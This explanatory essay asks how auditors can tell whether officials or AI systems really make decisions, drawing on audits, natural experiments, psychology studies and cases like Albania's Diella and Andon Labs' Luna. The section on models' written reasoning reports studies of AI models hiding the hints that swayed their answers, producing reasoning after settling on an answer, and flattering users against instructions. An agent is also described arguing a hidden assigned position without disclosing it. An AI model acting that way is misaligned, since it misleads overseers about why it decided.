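Airport security has used the idea for years. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener that the threat was artificial if she raised the alarm, or that she missed it if she didn't. The airport learns what share of threats each screener detects, which it could hardly learn from ordinary work because real bombs are so rare. The comparison with AI advice is imperfect because the screener has to notice an object, whereas an official has to notice an error and then contradict a system that has just given her the answer. A knife in a bag is also easier to recognise than an error such as an income figure that counts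 March twice.

Suppose the benefits office plants 60 errors and its officials catch none. If they caught a share *c* of such errors on average, they would miss all 60 with probability (1 − *c*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *c* is 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true catch rate is below about 5%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If something never happens in n attempts, its rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 3/60. By the same rule, officials who caught all 60 errors would probably miss fewer than 5% in the long run. If they caught 45, their estimated catch rate would be 75%, give or take 11 points.

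These figures are for the office as a whole and don't provide enough evidence to discipline any individual official. With 12 officials, each would see only five seeded cases, and one who missed all five could still have a true catch rate of up to 45%.

The catch rate also gives a flip rate if the auditor knows how often officials reject correct advice. Suppose an official rejects correct advice with probability *f* and catches wrong advice with probability *c*. If a claim ought to be refused, she refuses it with probability 1 − *f* when the AI advises refusal and with probability *c* when the AI wrongly advises granting it. The flip rate is the difference, 1 − *f* − *c*, and it is the same for claims that ought to be granted. Sam catches 5% of errors and rejects 5% of correct advice, both by accident, so the flip rate is again 0.90.

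Seeded cases can also show what a low override rate means, because the override rate divided by the catch rate is the highest error rate the AI could have. Offices A and B both overrode the AI in 1.8% of claims. If staff caught 90% of the seeded errors in A and 9% in B, the AI could be wrong in at most 2% of claims in A but up to 20% in B. Office A would then have much better grounds for saying that its staff agree with the AI because it is right. The calculation assumes that seeded errors are about as easy to catch as real ones.

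### Harm, suspicion and unrealistic errors

The most serious objection is that a test could hurt somebody. If an official accepts planted advice to refuse a claim and the payment system closes it, a family may go without money because of an experiment. The office can hold back every audited decision until a second person has checked it, as in the procedure above, but this delays the claim and protects the family only if the hold never fails. Somebody outside the team being tested also has to know which claims carry planted advice.

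Fictional claimants avoid the problem, provided their files look real. An office can create them from closed claims by changing the names, dates and amounts. Hospitals and emergency services have more reason than a benefits office to use fictional cases, because decisions there may take effect within minutes. If an office has to use live claims, it can limit the planted errors to ones that favour the claimant and correct them before it pays. But officials may scrutinise grants and refusals differently, so this test doesn't measure how often they catch wrongful refusals.

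Reviewers who know that a test is running may read more carefully than usual. Telling staff that test cases appear throughout the year, without revealing which they are, is still fairer than testing in secret, and staff who discover a secret test may afterwards trust neither their employer nor the AI. An auditor can then compare review times and override rates before and after the announcement. If the time spent on each file doubles in the first week and returns to normal by the third month, the auditor should use the later results. If officials stay careful, claimants benefit, and the testing programme has become part of the supervision.

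The frequency of planted errors also matters, because people who search images for a target tend to miss a larger share of them when targets are rare. If an AI is wrong in 1% of claims and the auditor plants errors in another 10%, officials will get used to finding mistakes and will perform better than in ordinary weeks. Planting one error in every 200 claims changes their behavior much less, but an office that handles 1,000 claims a week would then need 12 weeks to plant 60 errors.

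The planted errors may also be unlike the AI's own. If the auditor invents a claimant aged 180, everyone will catch it and the office's score will be inflated. If the error isn't visible on the screen, as with the double payment for March, nobody can catch it, and a catch rate of zero is a reason to change the screen rather than blame the official. Auditors can start with mistakes found through appeals or re-examined files and reproduce them in new claims. They can also give the same cases to experienced staff with no time limit. If those staff catch 80% of the errors and officials in the normal routine catch 10%, the workload or the advice probably explains most of the gap.

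Organisations have a reason not to run such tests, since a bad result would be evidence against them in court. A regulator could require the tests or submit its own cases under invented names. Submitting invented cases works best where anyone can apply, as with jobs or loans. An outsider can vary the applicant's details but can't change what the AI tells the recruiter without the organisation's cooperation.

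Even a well-run audit measures only how officials behave at the time of the audit. A claimant who was refused last spring wants to know what the official did with her file then, but by the time of an audit this winter, the office may have hired more staff, replaced the model or warned everyone that test cases are coming.

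## System errors and rule changes as tests of influence

To find out what officials did last spring, an investigator can look for a date when the AI's advice changed for reasons unrelated to the claims, such as a software update, a fault or a new rule. If decisions on the affected claims changed at the same time, the advice probably influenced them. Economists call this a natural experiment. It gives weaker evidence than a randomised audit because nobody controlled what else changed, but it works on decisions already on file.

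Suppose an update on 1 March lowered the income limit in the AI's settings from €1,500 to €1,400 without any change in the law. The AI's advice for claimants with incomes between those figures switched from "grant" to "refuse". Officials refused 12% of these claimants in the two months before the update and 70% in the two months after. Something else could explain part of that rise, such as a manager's demand for stricter decisions. But claimants earning €1,300 to €1,400 got the same advice throughout, and their refusal rate rose only from 8% to 13%. Subtracting this 5-point rise from the 58-point rise leaves 53 points as the effect of the advice. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the refusal rates of both groups would have changed equally without the update.

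The result could help a claimant with an income of €1,450 who was refused in April. Under the old advice, officials would have refused about 17% of people like her. By Tian and Pearl's formula, the probability that her refusal depended on the advice is at least 53/70, or about 76%.

### A fault in Allegheny County

Workers at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. If the program predicts a very high risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker can still close the report without an investigation if a supervisor approves.

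The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the program had calculated some scores from incomplete histories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the score the worker saw with the score that should have appeared. The two were usually equal or close.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the screen, they would have treated reports with the same displayed score alike. They never saw the correct score, so they must have picked up signs of risk from the call or from the county's records, which they could still open. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores in this range, compared with 15% of the others,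 which suggests that the workers had noticed real problems.

Workers also overrode the "mandatory" label. They sent 66% of all reports with this label to be investigated, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They closed the other 43% of the mislabelled reports, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Sam, who departs from the advice only by accident, would have closed about 5%. These figures are strong evidence that the workforce as a whole was not purely rubber-stamping, though a few individuals could still have worked like Sam.

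The program did influence decisions. Among reports whose correct score called for the "mandatory" label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% before the program to 71% after it. In a fuller analysis with a different sample, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a rise from 65% to 77%, while the share for all other reports fell from 61% to 49%. The county can investigate only a limited number of reports, so investigating more from one group means investigating fewer from the other. An auditor who treated the other reports as an unaffected comparison group would calculate an effect of 24 percentage points, twice the actual rise.

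Limited capacity can distort before-and-after comparisons in another way. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds less to the algorithm when it rates more people as high risk. An update that doubles the number of warnings may therefore lead officials to respond less to every warning, including those the old version would have issued.

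The main weakness of the Allegheny evidence is that the fault did not affect reports at random. A false zero could lower a score only if the family had a history to leave out, so reports with understated scores may have come from riskier families. This doesn't undermine the finding that workers used other information, but it means the figures can't be used to calculate a flip rate. Fogliato and colleagues found only slight signs of deference, mainly in 41 reports that wrongly carried the "mandatory" label. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for these as for similar reports without the label, and the investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. Neither result met the researchers' 1% standard for statistical significance.

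The workers could also consult the original records, and many had learned the job before the program existed, advantages that other reviewers may lack. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. The direction of an error can matter too. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where people had made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. Judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high.

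In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of child protection caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling risk scores but paid attention to extreme ones. An average flip rate would hide this difference. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised field experiment, looked at children whose reports workers had closed despite a high score. These children later suffered about as much harm as the average in the control group, so there was no sign that the workers had overridden the score carelessly.

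### Threshold comparison

Many systems turn a numerical score into a label at a cut-off. Cases just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so if outcomes jump there, the label probably caused the jump. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

Suppose the benefits office uses a program that gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. The official's screen shows "refuse" for scores of 70 or more and "grant" for lower ones, but not the score itself. The office's files show these refusal rates:

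| Score | Label | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | Grant | 30% |
| 67 | Grant | 32% |
| 68 | Grant | 34% |
| 69 | Grant | 36% |
| 70 | Refuse | 68% |
| 71 | Refuse | 70% |
| 72 | Refuse | 72% |
| 73 | Refuse | 74% |

On each side of the cut-off, the refusal rate rises by 2 percentage points for each point of score, perhaps because officials notice some of the warning signs that raise the score. If that trend had continued, officials would have refused 38% of claims scoring 70. They refused 68%, so the label added 30 percentage points, a flip rate of 0.30 for claims near the cut-off. Comparing the average refusal rates on the two sides, 33% and 71%, would give 38 percentage points, which overstates the label's effect because it includes part of the trend. With 100 claims at each score, the margin of error on the 30-point estimate is about 14 percentage points either way.

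The method fails if people edit scores to move claimants across the cut-off. Suppose officials who feel sorry for a claimant adjust an entry until her score falls from 70 to 69. The most sympathetic cases then collect just below the cut-off, and the refusal rate would jump at 70 even if officials ignored the label. An auditor may notice 150 claims at 69 and only 50 at 70, when neighbouring scores have about 100 each. A sudden change in claimants' ages or family sizes at the cut-off would also be suspicious.

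Nothing else relevant may change at the cut-off. If claims scoring 70 or more also go to a stricter team, the jump combines the effects of the label and the team. The score must also be fine-grained enough that cases with neighbouring scores are similar. Fogliato and colleagues rejected the method for Allegheny County because small steps in the score there could reflect important differences between families. Even a sound comparison provides little evidence about claims far from the cut-off, such as those scoring 20 or 95.

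### Sentencing scores in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent drug, theft and fraud offences. A prosecutor or probation officer adds up the points on a worksheet. If the total is below a cut-off, a tick on the cover sheet recommends an alternative to the usual jail or prison sentence. The judge can find the exact score in the pages after the cover sheet.

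Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those who just missed the recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to be jailed or imprisoned, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendation therefore influenced sentencing, but for most defendants near the cut-off it did not determine whether they were locked up. Judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one.

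Stevenson and Doleac checked for edited scores because the people completing the worksheets might want a particular sentence. Pile-ups of scores were hard to spot because many items were worth multiples of three points, and the totals were naturally uneven. So they also tested whether age, race, earlier convictions or the sentence in the ordinary guidelines changed abruptly at the cut-off, and found no sign of it.

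Stevenson and Doleac then compared sentences before and after the score's introduction, with ineligible offenders as the comparison group. The state had introduced the score to keep more eligible defendants out of prison, but the overall share who were locked up did not change. Judges had apparently treated a missing tick as a reason to be harsher. A separate score for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, so someone who had read only the rules would have predicted harsher sentencing. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from criticism for being lenient.

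Judges also systematically resisted the score's high-risk ratings of young people. Full compliance would have raised the imprisonment rate of defendants under 23 by 15 points relative to older defendants, but the actual relative increase was 4 points. The score's influence varied between judges and appeared to fade over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities had grown statewide, but disparities did grow among the judges who responded most to the score.

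Even a clear jump at the cut-off does not show whom the score influenced. Most convictions followed guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence before the judge approved it. Some of the apparent influence on judges may therefore have been influence on prosecutors.

### New bail advice in Kentucky

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 changed the advice to judges without changing the underlying predictions. Judges there decide whether people must post money to leave jail before trial. Court staff calculate a score and tell the judge whether the risk is low, moderate or high. The law recommended release without a money condition for everyone at low or moderate risk (a score below 14). A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

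*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined about 131,000 cases from a period when the scoring method stayed the same. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without a money condition rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31% to roughly 46%, while high-risk defendants saw no similar rise. Judges therefore followed the new recommendation in roughly 46% of low- and moderate-risk cases, but in about two thirds of those they would probably have made the same decision anyway.

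Albright also compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off. After the law changed, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without a money condition. But the risk level also changed at the cut-off, from high to moderate, and defendants just above it were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in release was 6.5 points. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation. Without the earlier records, an auditor would have overestimated the recommendation's effect by a factor of about two.

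The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this new requirement, the recommendation still increased release without a money condition by 30% to 40% for cases near the cut-off.

Since most judges already knew the risk level, the recommendation told them little new about the defendant. Albright argues that it protected them from blame if someone they released committed another crime. The cut-off of 14 was also a political choice, since matching judges' existing practice would have meant recommending leniency only for scores below 4. Much of the influence therefore belongs to the legislators who chose the cut-off, rather than to the algorithm.

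Judges still kept much of the control. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which covers Kentucky and Virginia, found that many judges ignored the recommendations that came with the scores. The Society also notes that judges vary widely in how readily they release low-risk defendants. Stevenson's earlier study found that the effects of Kentucky's reform eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright found that, at the same level of risk, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

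### Keeping the evidence

These studies were possible because somebody had kept the right records, and their gaps show what else an organisation should save. Beyond the ordinary decision record, an auditor needs:

- Every old version of the system in a form that still runs, with its settings and the exact times at which it started and stopped giving advice.
- The data as the system received them, even if they were wrong, with any corrections stored separately. Nobody could reproduce the Allegheny fault, so the researchers could not work out what scores it would have shown for earlier reports.
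- The exact score behind each label. Kentucky's court data contained only the risk levels, and Albright had to rebuild the scores from their components.
- Every edit to a score or its inputs, with the time and the name of the person who made it.
- Fault reports that state when the problem began and ended, and which cases it affected.
- The dates of other changes, such as new laws, staff cuts or performance targets. Virginia's sentencing commission kept a detailed history of changes to its guidelines. Kentucky's law also told police to stop making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright had to exclude those cases.

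An office can make a later test easier by running both the old and new versions for a few weeks after an update and storing the advice from each. Officials would see only the new version's advice. An auditor could then find the claims on which the versions disagreed and compare the officials' decisions on them with decisions on similar claims from before the update.

An organisation has more reason to discard fault reports than any other records, because they are also evidence of its mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that faults are common and that Allegheny County was unusual in being open about its own. A regulator could require organisations to keep these reports and the affected files for at least as long as people can challenge the decisions.

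## What reviewers and models say about their own decisions

When an organisation has run no audit and kept no old versions of its AI, an investigator can still ask how a decision came about. An official can say whether she read the file and why she refused the claim, and many AI models can write reasons for their answers. Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation in much the same way, by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

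### Reasons that miss the cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

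In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide. When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third said these had probably had an effect. Their reports still didn't match the cues' actual influence. For some answers nobody reported an effect, and for one, more than twice as many students reported an effect as the cue could have influenced.

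A third experiment is closer to the situation of an official who sees an AI's score. Sixty students guessed how the average student would behave in three situations, and some of them first learned what one randomly chosen person had done. This information swayed their guesses heavily in some situations and not at all in others, yet they reported the same moderate reliance on it every time. Likewise, an official who says she gave the AI's score "some weight" could have been influenced by it to almost any degree.

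Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain a choice mostly infer what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. These explanations are therefore accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An official who refuses a claimant earning three times the income limit can probably say why. The AI's advice is easy to notice too, but an official who thinks of herself as independent may not find it a plausible cause of her decision.

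These experiments show that sincere explanations can be wrong, but not how often. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they looked for situations where they expected people to be mistaken. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics of introspection have concluded too much from the stocking experiment, because they misidentify what it is that introspection should reveal. Someone may correctly report that one pair looked finer to her without knowing why.

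### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a concealed card to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it.

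People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they mentioned in later interviews are included. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this effect "choice blindness".

People may notice more than they admit, however. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computerised version with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not the person said anything. Johansson had earlier told the British Psychological Society that interviews with his participants ruled out the possibility that they were afraid to say something odd was going on. The pupil data don't fully settle what his participants knew, because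 the two experiments used different pictures and procedures, and pupils might widen before a person consciously recognises a swap.

Suppose an office changes an official's "grant" to "refuse" and later asks her to justify the refusal. She may give fluent reasons because she believes the decision was hers, or because she doesn't want to contradict the file in front of her manager. Either way, her reasons would not show an investigator that she had made the decision.

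### What the analysts said afterwards

Herdagdelen and colleagues also collected the analysts' own accounts in the trial where a coin flip set an AI agent's leanings. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, so at least 62% repeated its arguments without ever mentioning it.

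The analysts' memory of what they had chosen was much better evidence than their explanations of why. An interviewer also could not have identified the most deferential analysts by their confidence. KIberblick reports that those who always followed the agent's assigned side were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else, and that nobody suspected the agent's position had been assigned.

People can use someone else's argument and still decide for themselves. If the AI points out that a payslip is missing, Ruth can check the file, confirm that it is missing, and give that as her reason. She doesn't particularly need to say who noticed it first. People asked to justify a choice usually give their reasons and leave out where they heard them.

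The analysts' accounts are weak evidence because the agent would have supplied equally usable arguments for the other option. An analyst who sincerely found the case for yield per hectare convincing might have found the case for yield per unit of cost just as convincing if the coin had landed differently. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. An interviewer could try to tell which by asking for the best argument against the choice. An analyst who weighed both options should be able to give one, while an analyst who heard only the agent's case may struggle. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

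Calling an adviser useful reveals even less about its influence. In the experiment with 233 people, some advisers secretly promoted worse options, yet participants called them helpful in most cases. According to Nonalgorithmic, the figures for financial decisions were 87% and 79% for the two kinds of misaligned adviser, and 98% for the neutral one. A survey in which officials praise their AI therefore can't show that it hasn't influenced their judgement.

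### Whether a model's reasoning mentions the cue

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. To test this, researchers give a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. They have to repeat the runs because a model may also switch answers by chance.

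*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses the results of a 2025 Anthropic study as a baseline. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention in their reasoning the hints that had changed their answers. For some kinds of hint, they did so only 25% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (March 2026) extended the test to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found large differences between model families. In all of them, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion, than hints that involved breaking a rule. In a benefits office, a caseworker's note saying "looks like fraud to me" could sway the AI without the AI acknowledging it.

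*Lie to Me* also compared the models' reasoning with the final answers that users read. The reasoning often showed that a model had registered the hint when its answer did not mention it, and several models' answers left the hint out almost entirely. An office that saves only the AI's final explanation would lose the more informative text. But the reasoning can also mislead. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a study of models' internal activity that found some had settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning as if they were still working it out.

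These rates depend on how researchers count. A search for keywords related to the hint will count a model that mentions the professor's view only to dismiss it, and may miss one that refers to it in other words. Models also change quickly, so an office should test the version it uses instead of relying on a published average.

### Judgment or instruction

An AI's stated reasons can look faithful and still leave out why it took one side. In the analyst trial, even a careful reading of the agent's honest arguments would not have revealed its hidden instruction.

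The same could happen in the benefits office. Suppose someone adds "when in doubt, refuse" to the AI's instructions, and the AI refuses a claim, writing that the claimant's payslips don't cover the full period. That may be true and still not explain the refusal, because without the instruction the AI might have granted the claim and asked for the missing payslip. Asking the AI whether it was following an instruction doesn't solve the problem, because the instructions may also have shaped its answer.

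Finding the instruction doesn't prove that it had any effect either. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, checked all 17,930 turns from two studies of a GPT-4o-based career-advice agent against the agent's instructions. The agent followed easy-to-check rules, such as a limit on reply length. But it praised people in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter them, and it almost never challenged them despite an instruction to do so gently.

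An auditor therefore has to change the instruction and run the model again. If the AI refuses a claim in 90 of 100 runs with the instruction "when in doubt, refuse" and in 30 of 100 without it, the instruction raises the probability of refusal by 60 percentage points. If the figures are 90 and 88, the instruction makes little or no difference to the decision on this claim. The test is easier to run on a model than on an official, because a model started afresh does not remember the previous run. But it can't remove the preferences that the developer trained into the model, so it measures the effect of adding the office's instruction to the model as supplied, not the effect of everything people did to shape that model.

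*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that changing the description of a subject changed how some agents analysed identical numerical evidence about it. The paper notes that organisations rarely ask agents about the beliefs that guide these analytical choices or include those beliefs in the decision record. When Anthropic's alignment researchers investigate why a model misbehaved, they treat its written reasoning cautiously and consider it alongside what the model appeared to believe and which alternatives it had.

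### Drafts that become decisions

An investigator can also compare the AI's draft with the letter the official signed. Heavy overlap suggests that she added little to the wording, but she may still have considered the claim herself, since refusal letters consist largely of standard sentences and she has no reason to rewrite a correct one. Little overlap doesn't prove that she considered the claim, because she could have had a second AI rephrase the draft.

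Mistakes in the AI's drafts are more useful for telling whether an official checks them. Suppose 20 drafts give a payment date that contradicts the file. An official who corrects 18 of them was evidently comparing the drafts with the file, while one who signs all 20 unchanged probably wasn't checking dates.

US courts faced this problem long before AI, because judges sometimes ask the winning side's lawyer to draft their findings. In *Anderson v Bessemer City* (1985), a woman had sued a city for sex discrimination after it hired a man as recreation director. The trial judge ruled for her in a short memorandum and then asked her lawyer to write detailed findings. The appeal court distrusted this procedure and reversed the ruling, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. The Supreme Court criticised judges who copy such drafts, but held that findings a judge adopts word for word are still the court's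 own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

That rule settles who has formal authority over the findings. The Supreme Court also gave reasons for believing that this judge had reached his own conclusions, and they work equally well as a test for an AI's draft. He had announced the result and his essential findings before the lawyer wrote the draft. He let the city object to the draft at length, and his final text differed considerably from it. An AI's draft often gets less scrutiny than the lawyer's did, because the claimant may never see it and so can't object.

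Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers found serious errors in them. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit in an opinion that contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in an order that named people who were not parties to the case. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual review.

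The errors are strong evidence that nobody had properly checked the text. They are much weaker evidence that an AI determined the outcomes, since a judge can decide to block a law and leave a clerk to write the explanation. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law. A note telling the clerk the intended result, dated before the draft, would be good evidence that the judge had decided first.

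The admissions in the judges' letters deserve some weight because they were embarrassing to make. The judges' claim that their usual review would have caught the errors is less convincing, because it protects their reputations and outsiders can't check it. Drafts and editing histories from earlier cases would show how much that review normally changed.

### Asking better questions

An investigator will usually learn more by asking a reviewer what she did than by asking why she made her decision. "I considered all the circumstances" could describe any claim. A specific statement such as "I phoned the employer on 4 March because April's payslip was missing" is easy to disprove, since the phone log may show no call and April's payslip would not have been due by then. Details that appear in the file but not in the AI's advice are especially valuable, because the reviewer can't have got them from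 the advice.

When an official records her view before seeing the advice, that view is more useful to an investigator if it includes a reason, such as "grant, pay below the limit in all three months". If she later signs a refusal, the investigator can ask what changed her mind and look for it in the record.

An office could adapt the choice-blindness experiment to test how far it can trust its reviewers' explanations. An auditor takes copies of 20 claims that an official settled the day before and reverses the outcome on five of them. The auditor should first ask the official whether each outcome is the one she chose, because people may notice a swap without mentioning it, and then ask her to explain all 20. If she accepts four of the five reversed outcomes as her own and explains them as readily as the rest, her explanations of the other 15 are poor evidence that she decided those claims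 herself.

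## Finding people behind systems presented as autonomous

An investigator can question an official who signed a refusal, but if an organisation says that an AI made the decision, outsiders may not know whether there is anyone to question. They have to look for signs of people at work, such as wages and shift patterns, and find out what those people were able to change.

### Albania's AI minister

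Diella was a digital assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal, before Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister in September 2025. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the decree approving the new cabinet did not list Diella but gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, so Diella could not hold a minister's formal authority.

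Diella could still have had effective authority if officials signed whatever it recommended, but a month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that it had a decision-making role. On the portal it was still an avatar that gave simple answers, and the government had released no details about its training data, its code or the people supervising it. Rama had shown parliament a video in which the avatar defended its appointment, but a person could have written the speech, so it is not evidence that Diella could assess a bid.

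Later government statements also describe AI in procurement as a plan, and they carry some weight because they undercut the government's own publicity. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government aimed to introduce it by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In November, Rama said work on a new electronic procurement system was about to start. The Media and Information Agency reports that Diella will gather bidders' documents from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. A second assistant, Gjoni, will join it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

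The agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). This matters for the planned system because whoever maintains the software could change how it ranks bids. The investigation doesn't show that Diella influenced any tender.

If the government one day announces that Diella has awarded a contract, the following evidence would support the claim:

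- A rule published before the bids arrived, stating which criteria the system applies and what officials may change.
- A log showing that the system ranked the bids before any official had scored them.
- The minutes of any evaluation committee, including its members' own scores.
- Examples of tenders in which the officials preferred another bidder but the system's choice won.
- A test on copies of old tenders in which reversing the system's ranking also changed the winner.

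The log alone would not be enough, because officials could read the ranking and then pick their favourite. Tenders on which the officials favoured a different bid from the one the system ranked first would be much more informative.

### Purchases completed by hand

The shopping app Nate promised to let users buy from any online shop with a single tap. It would select the right size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the order. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this "without human intervention", apart from certain "edge cases". In April 2025, US prosecutors charged him with fraud. They allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New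 York). Saniger pleaded not guilty that December (*Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, MLex, 2025).

If the prosecutors' allegations are true, Nate already had the best evidence in its "automation rate dashboard", which Saniger hid from most employees and called a trade secret. Investors asked about automation before they put in money, but allegedly received only his assurances. The company raised more than $40 million. Hidden work on this scale is hard to keep secret, however, and the technology news site The Information reported on Nate's use of human labour in 2022, three years before the charges (Fortune, 2025).

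The prosecutors also allege that in autumn 2021, with the holiday season approaching, Saniger told engineers to build bots to complete some purchases. He had previously told investors that Nate did not use bots. A count of automated purchases would have risen once the bots started, even if the AI was doing no more than before. An auditor should therefore separately count purchases made by the AI, by bots and by people.

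The customer had already chosen the shoes, so the contractors had little to decide and mostly copied details into a form. The case is more about who did the work than who made a decision. Whether people or software did the work still matters to an investor, because a company that completes purchases by hand has to hire more people as it grows.

### Amazon's video reviewers

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, cameras and sensors track what customers take, and the system charges them after they leave. In April 2024, The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India watched and labelled videos to help make the bills accurate. Its source, who had worked on the technology, said about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review in mid-2022.

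Amazon called this description inaccurate. It said the reviewers mainly labeled video to improve the AI and checked only a small minority of shopping visits, when the system could not confidently determine what someone had bought.

The two sides agree that people watched videos, but disagree about how often this affected a bill. A worker can change a bill by correcting the list of items before Amazon charges the customer, but labeling the video after the charge can at most improve a later version of the AI. The times of each review and each charge would show which happened.

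Even a high review rate does not mean people determined most of the bills. If workers check 700 of 1,000 bills before payment and correct 5% of them, they change 35 bills. The software's answer stands in the other 965, although the workers could have changed 665 of those too. To settle the dispute, Amazon would have to replace "a small minority" with the number of bills workers checked before payment and the number they changed.

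### The dismissal at Andon Market

In 2026 an AI safety start-up called Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Luna is built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000 to spend. That August, many reports credited Luna with firing a worker. "The AI fired a human employee for repeated lateness", according to the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents.

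In Andon Labs' own account, its staff played a much larger part. The steps below are from The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, except the formal warning in step 3, which is from MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy but later lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna responded with warnings and extra training.
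2. Andon Labs' staff told Luna to look up its policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
3. Luna suggested a formal warning. After further guidance from the staff, it recommended dismissal.
4. The staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026) describes the staff's role similarly but appears to rely on the same account, so it adds little independent support.

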